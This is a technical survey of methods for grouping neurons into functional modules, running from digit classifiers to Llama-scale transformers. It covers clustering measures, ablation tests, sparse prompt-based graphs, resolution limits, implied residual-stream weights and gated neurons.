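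Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in networks with random weights. Part of this downstream agreement follows from the formulas. For the last hidden layer, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where $W$ holds the weights from neurons to logits and $p$ holds the ten digit probabilities. An untrained network gives every digit a probability of roughly 10%, so the Hessian is about a tenth of $W^\top W$, minus a correction for each neuron's average weight. Output sensitivity also measures $W^\top W$, so the two downstream measures can agree without any learned structure.

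The number of groups also doesn't show that training has produced anything, because trained and untrained networks both typically had between two and six groups per layer. Lange and colleagues suggest that this number reflects the MNIST images more than the training.

A high modularity score does not always mean that a network has modules whose parts work together. Dropout raised the score more than any other training method, especially for the upstream measures, but hardly changed the number of groups. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is off. They suggest that this also explains why dropout made the weights more separable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. All of these measures count a set of near-copies as a group, although it is closer to one neuron repeated several times.

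Researchers can also train a network so that neurons with similar effects have similar responses. *BEAN* (Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, 2019) penalises pairs of neurons that have similar outgoing weights but different activations.

### Testing groups for importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues designed tests that can screen groups of neurons without a person inspecting each one. The tests start from an ideal modular network, in which each group does one necessary job that no other group does. Such a group should be important, meaning accuracy drops when the group is turned off. Its neurons should also respond to the same kind of input, which Hod and colleagues call coherence.

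Hod and colleagues tested groups based on weights and groups based on activations. For the activation-based groups, they weighted the connection between each pair of neurons by their squared Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the activations rather than their values and so also captures curved relations. They measured activations before negative values were set to zero, because how far a neuron falls below zero may also carry information. They then used spectral clustering to produce 16 groups, or 32 in the ImageNet networks, and split each group by layer before testing it.

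The researchers measured coherence in two main ways:

- **By class.** They recorded the drop in accuracy for each class and took the difference between the largest drop and the smallest. A group that serves one digit should hurt that digit much more than the others.
- **By input.** They used gradients to construct an image that drives the whole group as hard as possible, and recorded how strong a response it produced. If one image can drive all the neurons strongly, they probably respond to related features.

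To combine the results for a network, they rank each group against its 19 random counterparts, convert the rank to a percentile $p_i$ (low if the group did better than most), and compute the Fisher statistic, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i$. Groups that are no better than random give about 0.98. If every group beat all 19 of its counterparts, the statistic would be about 3.7. The activation-based groups gave these values:

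| Network | Importance | Coherence by class | Coherence by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 1.73 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.92 | – |

Groups based on weights did about as well overall, and better on importance in the digit MLP, where they scored 2.13. Hod and colleagues found this surprising because the weights contain no information about how the network behaves on real images.

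The groups in the digit MLP mostly don't recognise particular digits. Switching off one of them spread the damage more evenly over the ten digits than switching off random neurons did. This was not just because the groups mattered less, since switching off the weight-based groups did more damage on average than switching off random ones, and the damage was still more evenly spread. A related test, of whether the network confidently assigns a group's constructed image to one class, also found little evidence of this kind of specialisation.

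The evidence for coherence by input was stronger, but the effect in digit networks was small. In the MLP, the constructed image produced a response only about 4% stronger in a typical activation-based group than in a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, the response was roughly twice as strong as in a random group.

Redundancy could explain some of that. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with dropout, and one image can activate a whole group of near-identical neurons. Hod and colleagues also tested versions of the network without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have less redundancy. They report that importance and coherence often persisted or increased. However, for these networks the paper's tables list the same sixteen results for the switching-off tests and the image tests. One set looks like a copying error, so the evidence against redundancy is weaker than it appears.

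The same researchers put the findings more strongly in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, where Casper, Hod and colleagues describe image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The word "highly" overstates the findings. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to pick out groups that deserve a closer look, and acknowledge that the tests don't show what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

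### Groups in larger vision models

More recent work on image classifiers does try to name each group and connect it to others. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, analyse ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, two ImageNet classifiers, one class at a time. They start from the logit for a class such as "bee" and work backwards through the layers:

1. Crop images of the class into patches of various sizes. For each neuron of interest, collect the 50 patches that activate it most.
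2. Find the neurons in the previous layer that matter most to it, usually 16 of them. Ideally, these would be the neurons whose removal changes the top 50 patches most. Trying every combination is impossible, so the method ranks neurons by integrated gradients, which estimate a neuron's contribution by averaging the gradient as its activation grows from zero to its actual value.
3. Sort each neuron's 50 patches into sets of similar patches.
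4. Put two neurons in the same group if one of the first neuron's sets resembles one of the second's.

The last step allows a neuron to join several groups, so one that responds to both petals and wings can belong with the petal neurons and the wing neurons. None of the digit methods above allows this. The method forms groups upstream, by comparing the patches that neurons respond to, but it chooses which neurons to group by their effect on the next layer.

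Cao and colleagues tested the chosen neurons on 50 random classes by switching off either those neurons or all the others in the same layers. Switching off the chosen neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off equally many random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while switching off random neurons made hardly any difference. Keeping only the chosen neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. In ResNet50, keeping 50% more neurons improved accuracy only a little.

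These experiments are stronger evidence for how the method selects neurons than for how it groups them. The method selects neurons for their importance, so the selected neurons should outperform random ones under any grouping. A test of the grouping would compare one group with an equally large set of selected neurons taken from different groups.

The closest the paper comes to this is a case study of why ResNet50 mistakes other images for bees. In a late layer, Cao and colleagues found groups for pink petals, for green backgrounds and for the bee itself. Most of the images that the model wrongly called bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. To measure this, they used

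$M = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \ln \frac{|h_s|}{\max |h_s|}\right)$

which averages over the $n$ neurons in the group and falls close to zero if any one of them is nearly inactive. When they switched off these groups, the model no longer predicted "bee", whereas random neurons made almost no difference. They then looked for the images whose "bee" logit fell most after each group was off. These images did contain petals, green backgrounds or bees, as the groups' names suggested. That is good evidence for the names, though only for three groups in one class.

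Cao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name the groups and explain how each layer's groups build on those in the previous layer. Their demonstration for the class "great white shark" looks sensible, but it is weaker evidence than the ablations because a fluent explanation is easy to produce for almost any set of similar images.

### How much the digit results establish

Naming a group of neurons in a digit classifier may be too easy because the ten possible labels are known. Every group's average profile has its largest correlation with some output, so even a random set of neurons can be named after a digit. Watanabe did not compare the groups with random ones. Tests by Hod and colleagues also suggest that digits are often the wrong names.

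Researchers have struggled to explain even tiny networks that classify handwritten digits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes an attempt to understand fully connected MNIST classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, about the size of the networks whose neurons Lange and colleagues grouped. A classifier without a hidden layer is easy to explain because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the individual neurons seemed inscrutable. The researchers wrote that they knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks classify these images.

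Dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, looks for directions in the activations instead of sorting neurons into groups. It produced features that resembled templates, often several for each digit, corresponding to slightly different ways of writing it. The features had matching logit effects, so a feature for a kind of 0 raised the probability of "0". A network could plausibly work this way, because an image shows only one digit, so few templates are active at once and the network could store many of them in superposition with little interference.

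But Anthropic found no clear sign that the features were more than clusters of similar images. If a network used a definite number of features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary reached that number and slowly after that, but the researchers found no such change. A low error required either about as many features as training images or many features active on each image. The researchers saw the matching logit effects as the best evidence that the features were real. That evidence isn't decisive, because a cluster of images of 0 could also yield a direction that raises the logit for "0". Grouping neurons by their responses could likewise mistake structure in the images for structure in the network.

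Later work offers partial accounts of digit classifiers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with a product, so that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The logit for a digit is then a quadratic function of the input and splits exactly into separate terms:

$z = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$

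Each eigenvector $v_i$ can be drawn as an image, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how much it counts for or against the digit. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. One with a negative eigenvalue detects an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. Keeping only a handful of terms per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, and the top eigenvectors were similar across training runs.

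This is a much better explanation than any of the groupings give, and it includes the parts of digits that Anthropic had looked for but not found. However, it does not use groups of neurons, since each eigenvector can draw on all of them. It also applies only to networks with this special design. Pearce and colleagues had to add noise to the training images to get clean pictures, because without it the eigenvectors focused on stray pixels near the edges of some images.

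*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) analyzes neurons individually rather than in groups. It describes each neuron in LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, by how strongly its activation counts for or against each digit. To test these descriptions, the researchers intervened on the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against a given digit. One version of the test succeeded every time for nine of the ten digits, and another succeeded about 60% of the time for seven digits. These results show that the neurons affect the output as described, but not how the network computes their activations from the pixels.

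None of this work provides a known correct grouping to compare results against. Lange and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious that recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution. If it doesn't, a method that works properly may find no good groups in a digit classifier, so finding neat groups may be a sign that the method isn't working.

Tasks with an answer known in advance are more informative. For one public challenge, Stephen Casper trained a classifier to label MNIST images by a secret yes-or-no rule. The answer was "yes" if the image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes how the winners worked out the rule by hand. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from a single eigenvector, without looking at any data.

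Hod and colleagues provide the nearest equivalent for neuron groups. They trained MLPs on the same kind of side-by-side addition task that Filan and colleagues used, which favours processing the two halves of the image separately. They used a version of Watanabe's method to plot how each first-layer group correlated with the pixels. Almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image, which was much less true of random groups of the same size.

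## From hundreds of neurons to hundreds of thousands

Most grouping methods start by comparing pairs of neurons. A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. One of Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, for a total of 192 neurons and 18,336 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752 neurons and about 105 billion pairs. It has about 2,400 times as many neurons as the digit classifier but about 5.7 million times as many pairs.

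Work that grows only in proportion to the number of neurons is still affordable. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe every neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, at about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. At the same price per description, describing every pair of neurons would cost nearly $5 billion.

### Why the full table becomes impractical

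At four bytes per pair, a table of similarities takes up 73 kilobytes for the digit classifier and 421 gigabytes for Llama, whose weights take up only about 16 gigabytes. Filling in Llama's table with correlations over ten million prompts would require about $10^{18}$ multiplications, which a single data-centre GPU could do in a day or less. The table's size is the greater difficulty, because it exceeds the memory of most GPUs and spectral clustering has to read all of it many times.

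One solution is to work on one layer at a time, as Lange and colleagues did with their digit classifiers. A single Llama layer has about 103 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. But then no group can span several layers, so this approach could not group the six "an" neurons described earlier, which are in six different layers.

Spectral clustering also needs the first $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix as large as the table. Standard algorithms find them by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication takes about 210 billion steps with a full table for Llama, but would take about 9 million if each neuron had links to only 20 others. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) notes that these algorithms converge faster when the gap between the $k$th eigenvalue and the next is large. Groups as weakly separated as those in digit classifiers probably leave only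 a small gap. *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) points out that the amount of computation also grows with the number of groups. Finding 5,000 groups means computing 5,000 eigenvectors and then running k-means on points with 5,000 coordinates each.

Filan and colleagues' experience is weaker evidence of this problem than it looks. They used the 192-neuron classifier, on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, because a training method that relied on eigenvalues was too slow for larger networks. According to a footnote, a coding problem caused much of the slowness. They did cluster large ImageNet networks, but the results were less stable, so they ran k-means from 100 random starting points instead of the usual ten.

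### Building a sparse graph from prompts

The usual remedy is a sparse graph, which keeps only the strongest links. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* recommends linking each item to its nearest neighbours, but warns that the results can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built. It also cautions that the rules of thumb it offers have no firm theoretical basis. Finding the nearest neighbours can still require comparing every pair.

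Shilov and colleagues avoid the comparison by starting from prompts. For each prompt, they score every neuron by

$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and the prediction is sensitive to it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once, whereas switching them off one at a time would take 458,752 runs per prompt.

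The method then keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. That gives 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs per prompt, or about 112 billion pairs to count over ten million prompts. This is roughly nine million times less work than correlating every pair of neurons over the same prompts.

Raw counts of joint appearances would favour neurons that are often influential. Suppose two neurons each make the list on a million of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 100,000 times. Two neurons that each make the list on 1,000 prompts would appear together only 0.1 times on average, so five joint appearances would be striking. Shilov and colleagues therefore weight each link by a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce, and drop links that score below 8. They also require at least five joint appearances, because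 a single chance appearance together can produce a huge z-score for neurons that very rarely make the list.

This approach assumes that a few neurons account for most of the model's output on each prompt. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". But they measured only the difference between two logits, and they set the other neurons to their average activations. Reproducing the whole prediction with the other neurons set to zero is much harder. Their scoring method also needs only one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they compared it with used ten.

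Keeping five neurons per layer also loses information. A neuron that ranks sixth in its layer on every prompt never enters the graph, while a layer that contributes almost nothing still supplies five neurons.

Size also affects the checks. Testing 5,000 groups on ten million prompts would mean 50 billion combinations, each needing several ablations. Shilov and colleagues test a group on a prompt only if at least one of its neurons is among the top five in its layer. They may miss prompts where a group matters but none of its neurons is in the top five.

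### How many groups to look for

The results don't support matching the number of groups in an MNIST classifier to the dataset's ten labels. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and conjectured that their findings hold for any number that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons. Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six groups in a layer, though their count gives small groups little weight, since it is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the group sizes. A layer with one group of 58 neurons and six neurons on their own would count as 1.6 groups rather than seven.

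In a language model, it is even less clear what the groups should be. The model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, but the groups should not correspond to single tokens, because the "an" neurons help to predict any word that begins with a vowel.

A jump in the eigenvalues sometimes indicates how many groups there are. For the two triangles joined by a weak edge, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.06, 1.41, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.53, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. This rule works well for clearly separated groups, but *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* shows that the jump disappears when groups overlap heavily.

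Without such a jump, a fixed number of groups is arbitrary, and a small number hides rare functions. Dividing Llama into 12 groups would put an average of 38,000 neurons in each. The six "an" neurons would make up 0.016% of such a group, so neither the group's average activity nor the effect of switching it off would reveal what those six neurons do.

Choosing the number of groups by modularity score does not solve this. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider a ring of 30 cliques (sets of nodes that all link to one another), each with five nodes and a single link to the next clique. Treating each clique as its own group gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs raises it to 0.888. In a ring of 20 cliques, keeping the cliques separate scores higher. Whether two cliques merge therefore depends on how many others are in the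 ring, even though the two themselves are unchanged.

Fortunato and Barthélemy show that maximising modularity can merge groups, even cliques, when each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, where $L$ is the number of links in the whole network. If each of Llama's neurons had 20 links, $L$ would be about 4.6 million and the threshold about 1,500 links. A clique of 55 neurons has just under that many, and a group of six neurons can have at most 15.

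The constant Potts model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced, removes the dependence on the size of the network. It looks for the division that maximises

$\sum_c (e_c - \gamma n_c^2)$

where $e_c$ is the total weight of the links inside group $c$, counting each link twice, and $n_c$ is the number of nodes in the group. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ sets how dense the links between two groups must be before merging them pays off. Two of the five-node cliques score $40 - 50\gamma$ apart and $42 - 100\gamma$ together, so they merge only if $\gamma$ is below 0.04. The rest of the ring makes no difference.

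The researcher no longer has to choose the number of groups, but must choose how tightly linked a group should be. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues studied a related model in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, and knew of no principle for choosing the corresponding parameter in advance. They also doubted that any single setting could find all the groups when group sizes vary widely.

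Shilov and colleagues' results fit that warning. They tried 14 values of $\gamma$ between 0.25 and 2,048. The values can be this large because the link weights are z-scores. The best single value, 256, produced groups that explained at least one layer's contribution on 5.7% of new prompts. The best pair, 128 and 512, reached 8.1%. Six values together reached 10.3%, and all 14 barely improved on that. The increase shows that no single value finds all the useful groups. It doesn't show that every value finds real groups, because adding more candidate groups can never lower the percentage.

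A rare function can also disappear before anyone divides the graph. If two neurons both have an activation of 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, their correlation is 1 but their covariance is only 0.0001, so a method based on raw covariance would give their link very little weight. Z-scores avoid this problem, but a function that appears on fewer than five of the ten million prompts still cannot produce a link. Shilov and colleagues added about 500,000 prompts from sources such as program code, quizzes and texts that switch language, and acknowledge that the groups they find depend on the data.

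### How many neurons a token needs

Neurons in larger models might be easier to group if the models used fewer of them at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test keeps the most active neurons on each token, sets the others to zero, and finds how many a model needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. That limit comes from an experiment on a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

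Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning that they run all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
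|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Gemma 3 shows the largest rise, twentyfold, partly because it covers the widest range of sizes. In every family, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

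The falling share of neurons needed per token favours grouping, because it leaves more room for groups with narrow functions. The average neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model is needed on about one token in five, compared with nearly two in five in the smallest. But the rising number of needed neurons makes any one prediction harder to explain in full. With groups of 128 neurons, the largest that Shilov and colleagues allow, covering the neurons needed for one token would take at least 110 groups in the smallest model and about 2,200 in the largest. Using only 110 groups in the largest model would require about 2,600 neurons per group. The counts don't show which neurons are needed together, so they are compatible with either bigger groups or more groups.

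The 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons per token by this measure, while Shilov and colleagues' sparse graph records 150 per prompt in a Llama model of similar size.

However, the measure probably overestimates how many neurons matter, because it ranks them by activation rather than by influence on the prediction. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues built groups from activations alone, and these groups covered 2.7% of new prompts. Including the gradient raised coverage to 9.9%. Ranking neurons by influence might therefore keep the loss within the same limit using far fewer neurons.

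The limit itself may also affect the trend. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the permitted increases are 0.087 and 0.058, and the stricter limit could account for some of the extra neurons. Because the limit applies to the average loss, a model could also lose a rare ability entirely without exceeding it. For example, the loss could double on 2.9% of typical tokens and stay the same on all others.

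The share is harder to interpret for the six mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the router chose, but left intact another expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share was 18%, or 12% when it ranked all the active neurons together. Routing would also complicate grouping, because neurons in the same expert run on the same tokens. Grouping neurons by how often they matter together could therefore partly reproduce the model's built-in experts.

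## How transformer layers change the connections to be grouped

In a digit MLP, each layer feeds only the next, so the weight matrices are the graph that Filan and colleagues cluster. A transformer has no weight matrix between the neurons of one MLP block and those of the next. Each MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, which all later blocks take as input, so a neuron can directly affect neurons in any later layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and therefore 32 × 31/2 = 496 pairs of connected layers, compared with 31 if each layer fed only the next.

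### Weights that no matrix contains

The simplest graph would treat the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates as extra nodes and link them to the neurons using the model's actual weights. But those coordinates are arbitrary, since rotating the stream and the weights that read from and write to it would change the whole graph without changing the model's outputs. This may be one reason Golechha and colleagues found so little structure when they clustered single weight matrices in Pythia-70m.

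Multiplying weights together removes the coordinates from the graph. Suppose an early neuron $u$ has activation $n_u$ and adds $n_u w_u$ to the stream. A later neuron $t$ with input weights $v_t$ computes $x \cdot v_t$, where $x$ is a sum that still includes the early neuron's output. So

$x \cdot v_t = n_u (w_u \cdot v_t) + (\text{the rest of the stream}) \cdot v_t$

The dot product $w_u \cdot v_t$ therefore acts as an implied weight between the two neurons, and rotating the stream does not change it. In a stream of three numbers, a neuron that writes (2, 0, 1) has an implied weight of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 to a neuron that reads with (1, 5, −1). Its implied weight to a neuron that reads with (1, 5, −2) is zero, even though both neurons use the first and third coordinates.

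This calculation follows from the residual-stream view in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Using it between distant layers makes more sense if a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons write in a nearly fixed basis across most layers.

Almost every pair of neurons in different layers has some implied weight, which is a problem for clustering by n-cut. Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute dot product of about 0.012. Each Llama neuron has 444,416 neurons in other layers, so at that average its implied weights would add up to about 5,500. If ten neurons in ten different layers all had implied weights of 1 to one another, the maximum for vectors of this length, each would have a total weight of only 9 inside the group, and 99.8% of the group's edge weight would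 leave it. For groups in the digit classifiers, the figure was between about 70% and 84%.

Dropping weak edges solves this part of the problem. Among Llama's 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, random vectors would produce only about 15 dot products larger than 0.1. But trained vectors are not random, and training cannot set all 102 billion implied weights independently, because the MLP blocks have only about 5.6 billion weights in total. Some implied weights will be large only as a side effect of how training set others.

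Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the block using sparsely active features. They then calculated all of the roughly 331 million implied weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest implied weight directly from "IN" to a logit raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

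Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size, so a threshold on size cannot separate them. Ranking the weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities worked better. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), and the top-ranked weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The same ranking might help remove unhelpful connections from a graph of neurons, but this experiment did not use neurons as nodes, and its one-layer model has no connections between MLP blocks. Estimating the effects also took about 537 million tokens for a model nearly 3,000 times smaller than Llama.

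### What an implied weight leaves out

An implied weight describes the direct connection exactly only in a model without normalisation, such as the tiny one above. Most models divide the residual stream by its overall size before each block uses it, so an early neuron's output has less effect if other components have added a lot to the stream. On any one prompt, this division scales all the inputs to a given neuron equally, so it doesn't change which input is largest, but it does make implied weights in different layers hard to compare.

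Attention provides further routes between neurons because it can copy an early neuron's output to a later position and transform it on the way. The strength of this effect depends on the prompt. Neurons in intermediate layers can also pass on or counteract the early neuron's effect.

Other components that write to the residual stream can make even a large weight irrelevant. In the tiny model, one feature responds to newlines, but its largest positive implied weights come from positions in the text. Someone reading only the weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position, because position affects it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount.

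Arora and colleagues deal with most of these omissions by calculating edges separately for each prompt. They hold the normalisation factor and the attention weights constant at their values on that prompt, then measure how a small change in one neuron's activation changes another's. The edge from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ is

$n_s \, \frac{\partial n_t}{\partial n_s}$

which they rescale by how much $t$ contributes to the output, so that edges into unimportant neurons count for little. They got the best results when they blocked routes through the MLP blocks in between, leaving only direct effects and effects through attention. About 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons then preserved over 80% of Llama's preference for the correct verb form.

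These edges describe one prompt, so grouping the neurons of a whole model would require combining the edges from many prompts. An alternative that takes less compute is to reduce an implied weight if its two ends are rarely active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, researchers found that many implied weights between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. Both approaches require running the model on text, so weight-based grouping loses its main advantage of needing no data.

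Skipped layers are much less of a problem for methods that group neurons by response or effect. Correlations can be calculated between the activations of neurons in any layers, and one backward pass accounts for every route from a neuron to the output. Shilov and colleagues could therefore find groups that span many layers without calculating implied weights.

### Neurons with two input vectors

Llama, OLMo and many other recent models have gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the common version called SwiGLU:

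$n = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot v_{\text{gate}}) \, (x \cdot v_{\text{in}}), \quad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$

Swish is close to $z$ for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. A neuron in the usual digit MLP is either off or positive, but a gated neuron can be active with either sign, and each sign can arise in two ways:

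| $x \cdot v_{\text{gate}}$ | $x \cdot v_{\text{in}}$ | Activation | What the neuron does with its output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds it |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts it |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Subtracts a little of it |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Adds a little of it |

For weight-based grouping, each pair of neurons now has two implied weights, one to the later neuron's gate and one to its other input. Neither has a fixed effect, because the two inputs multiply. If the gate is near zero, the other input hardly matters. Using only one of a neuron's two input vectors can give misleading groups. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two input vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, so two neurons could look alike by one vector and unrelated by the other.

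Arora and colleagues include both inputs using a correction called the half rule. If an activation is a product $ab$, the usual gradient method assigns a credit of $ab$ to each factor, for a total of twice the activation. The half rule halves each credit, so the total equals $ab$.

The sign of an implied weight can also be arbitrary. Reversing both $v_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector of a gated neuron reverses the sign of its activation but leaves its contribution to the layer's output unchanged. It also changes the sign of the implied weight from this neuron to every later one. Taking absolute values, as Filan and colleagues did for digit classifiers, removes this difference. Flipping correlation profiles, as Watanabe did, is justified here for a similar reason.

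But absolute values also hide the difference between what Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment neurons, which detect a direction in the stream and add more of it, and depletion neurons, which detect a direction and remove it. In all 12 models they studied, neurons tended towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the later ones. A graph of absolute implied weights could therefore link an early neuron that strengthens the prediction "review" to a late one that weakens it as strongly as it links two neurons that both strengthen it.

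Function-based methods can miss part of what a neuron does when they treat its positive and negative activations as one response, or look only at the positive ones. Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. When the neuron's activation is negative, the model subtracts its output vector, which makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

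One fix is to give each neuron two entries in the grouping, one for each sign. Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons, and inneratom-ai defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues likewise attach a plus or minus to each neuron in their groups. For Llama, using two entries per neuron would double the number of entries to 917,504.

Even two entries are not always enough. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token "again". On 67.7% of tokens its gate was positive and its other input negative, so the neuron subtracted "again". The strongest cases usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.3% of tokens both inputs were negative, so the neuron added "again". In the strongest of these cases, "again" was often the correct next token or at least a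 plausible one, for instance after "once". The neuron also added "again" when both inputs were positive, but the researchers found no pattern in the text. An entry for all positive activations would mix the two kinds of cases in which the neuron adds "again". Because activations are larger when the gate is positive, a list of the strongest examples would probably show only the cases where the researchers found no pattern.

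Activations on the negative side of the gate are small, but ignoring them is risky. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied a few neurons in each MLP block whose inputs have an unusual, non-bell-shaped distribution. In the paper's conference version, setting only these neurons' negative inputs to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons of other kinds left performance on those tests largely intact, even when the overall damage to the model's predictions was equal.

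Shilov and colleagues score neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, so the graph does not record whether a neuron's activation was positive or negative, or whether the neuron supported or opposed the top prediction. A group can therefore contain neurons that work against each other. Separate entries for each combination of activation sign and effect on the prediction would fix this with little extra computation per prompt, but each entry would appear on fewer prompts, making rare functions harder to detect.

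### Groups spread over several positions

A digit classifier computes each neuron's activation once per image, whereas a transformer computes it once per token, so each Llama neuron has 100 activations on a 100-token prompt. Correlating two neurons therefore requires choosing which activations to pair. The obvious choice, pairing those at the same token, can miss neurons that belong to the same computation but are never active at the same token. Given "2+5=", for example, one neuron might be active at the 2 and another at the equals sign, with attention carrying the information between them.

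Shilov and colleagues use this example to explain a limitation of their method. They score and ablate neurons only at the last position, so they cannot find groups that act at several positions. Their sufficiency test has the same limitation. They switch off all neurons outside the group in a set of layers, but only at the last position, so every neuron still works normally at earlier positions and attention still carries the results to the last position. A group that passes the test is therefore sufficient only given what the rest of the model has already computed from the earlier text.

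This matters more for some groups than for others. The "an" neurons depend mainly on whether the current token is "an", which is already available at the last position. Another group of seven neurons helps Llama copy a filename, "Delta.exe", from earlier in the prompt. The model has to find the filename before it can copy it, and induction heads, a type of attention head that continues repeated text, are a known mechanism for copying. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the neurons may work with such heads but did not test this. If they do, the seven neurons are only the part of the mechanism in MLP blocks at the last position.

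Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes. This works well for a single prompt, but the nodes don't match up across prompts, because the seventh token may be a verb in one text and a comma in another. Prompts that follow a template avoid the mismatch. But a researcher who writes templates has to decide in advance which behaviours to study, and running a grouping method on ten million ordinary prompts was meant to avoid that decision.

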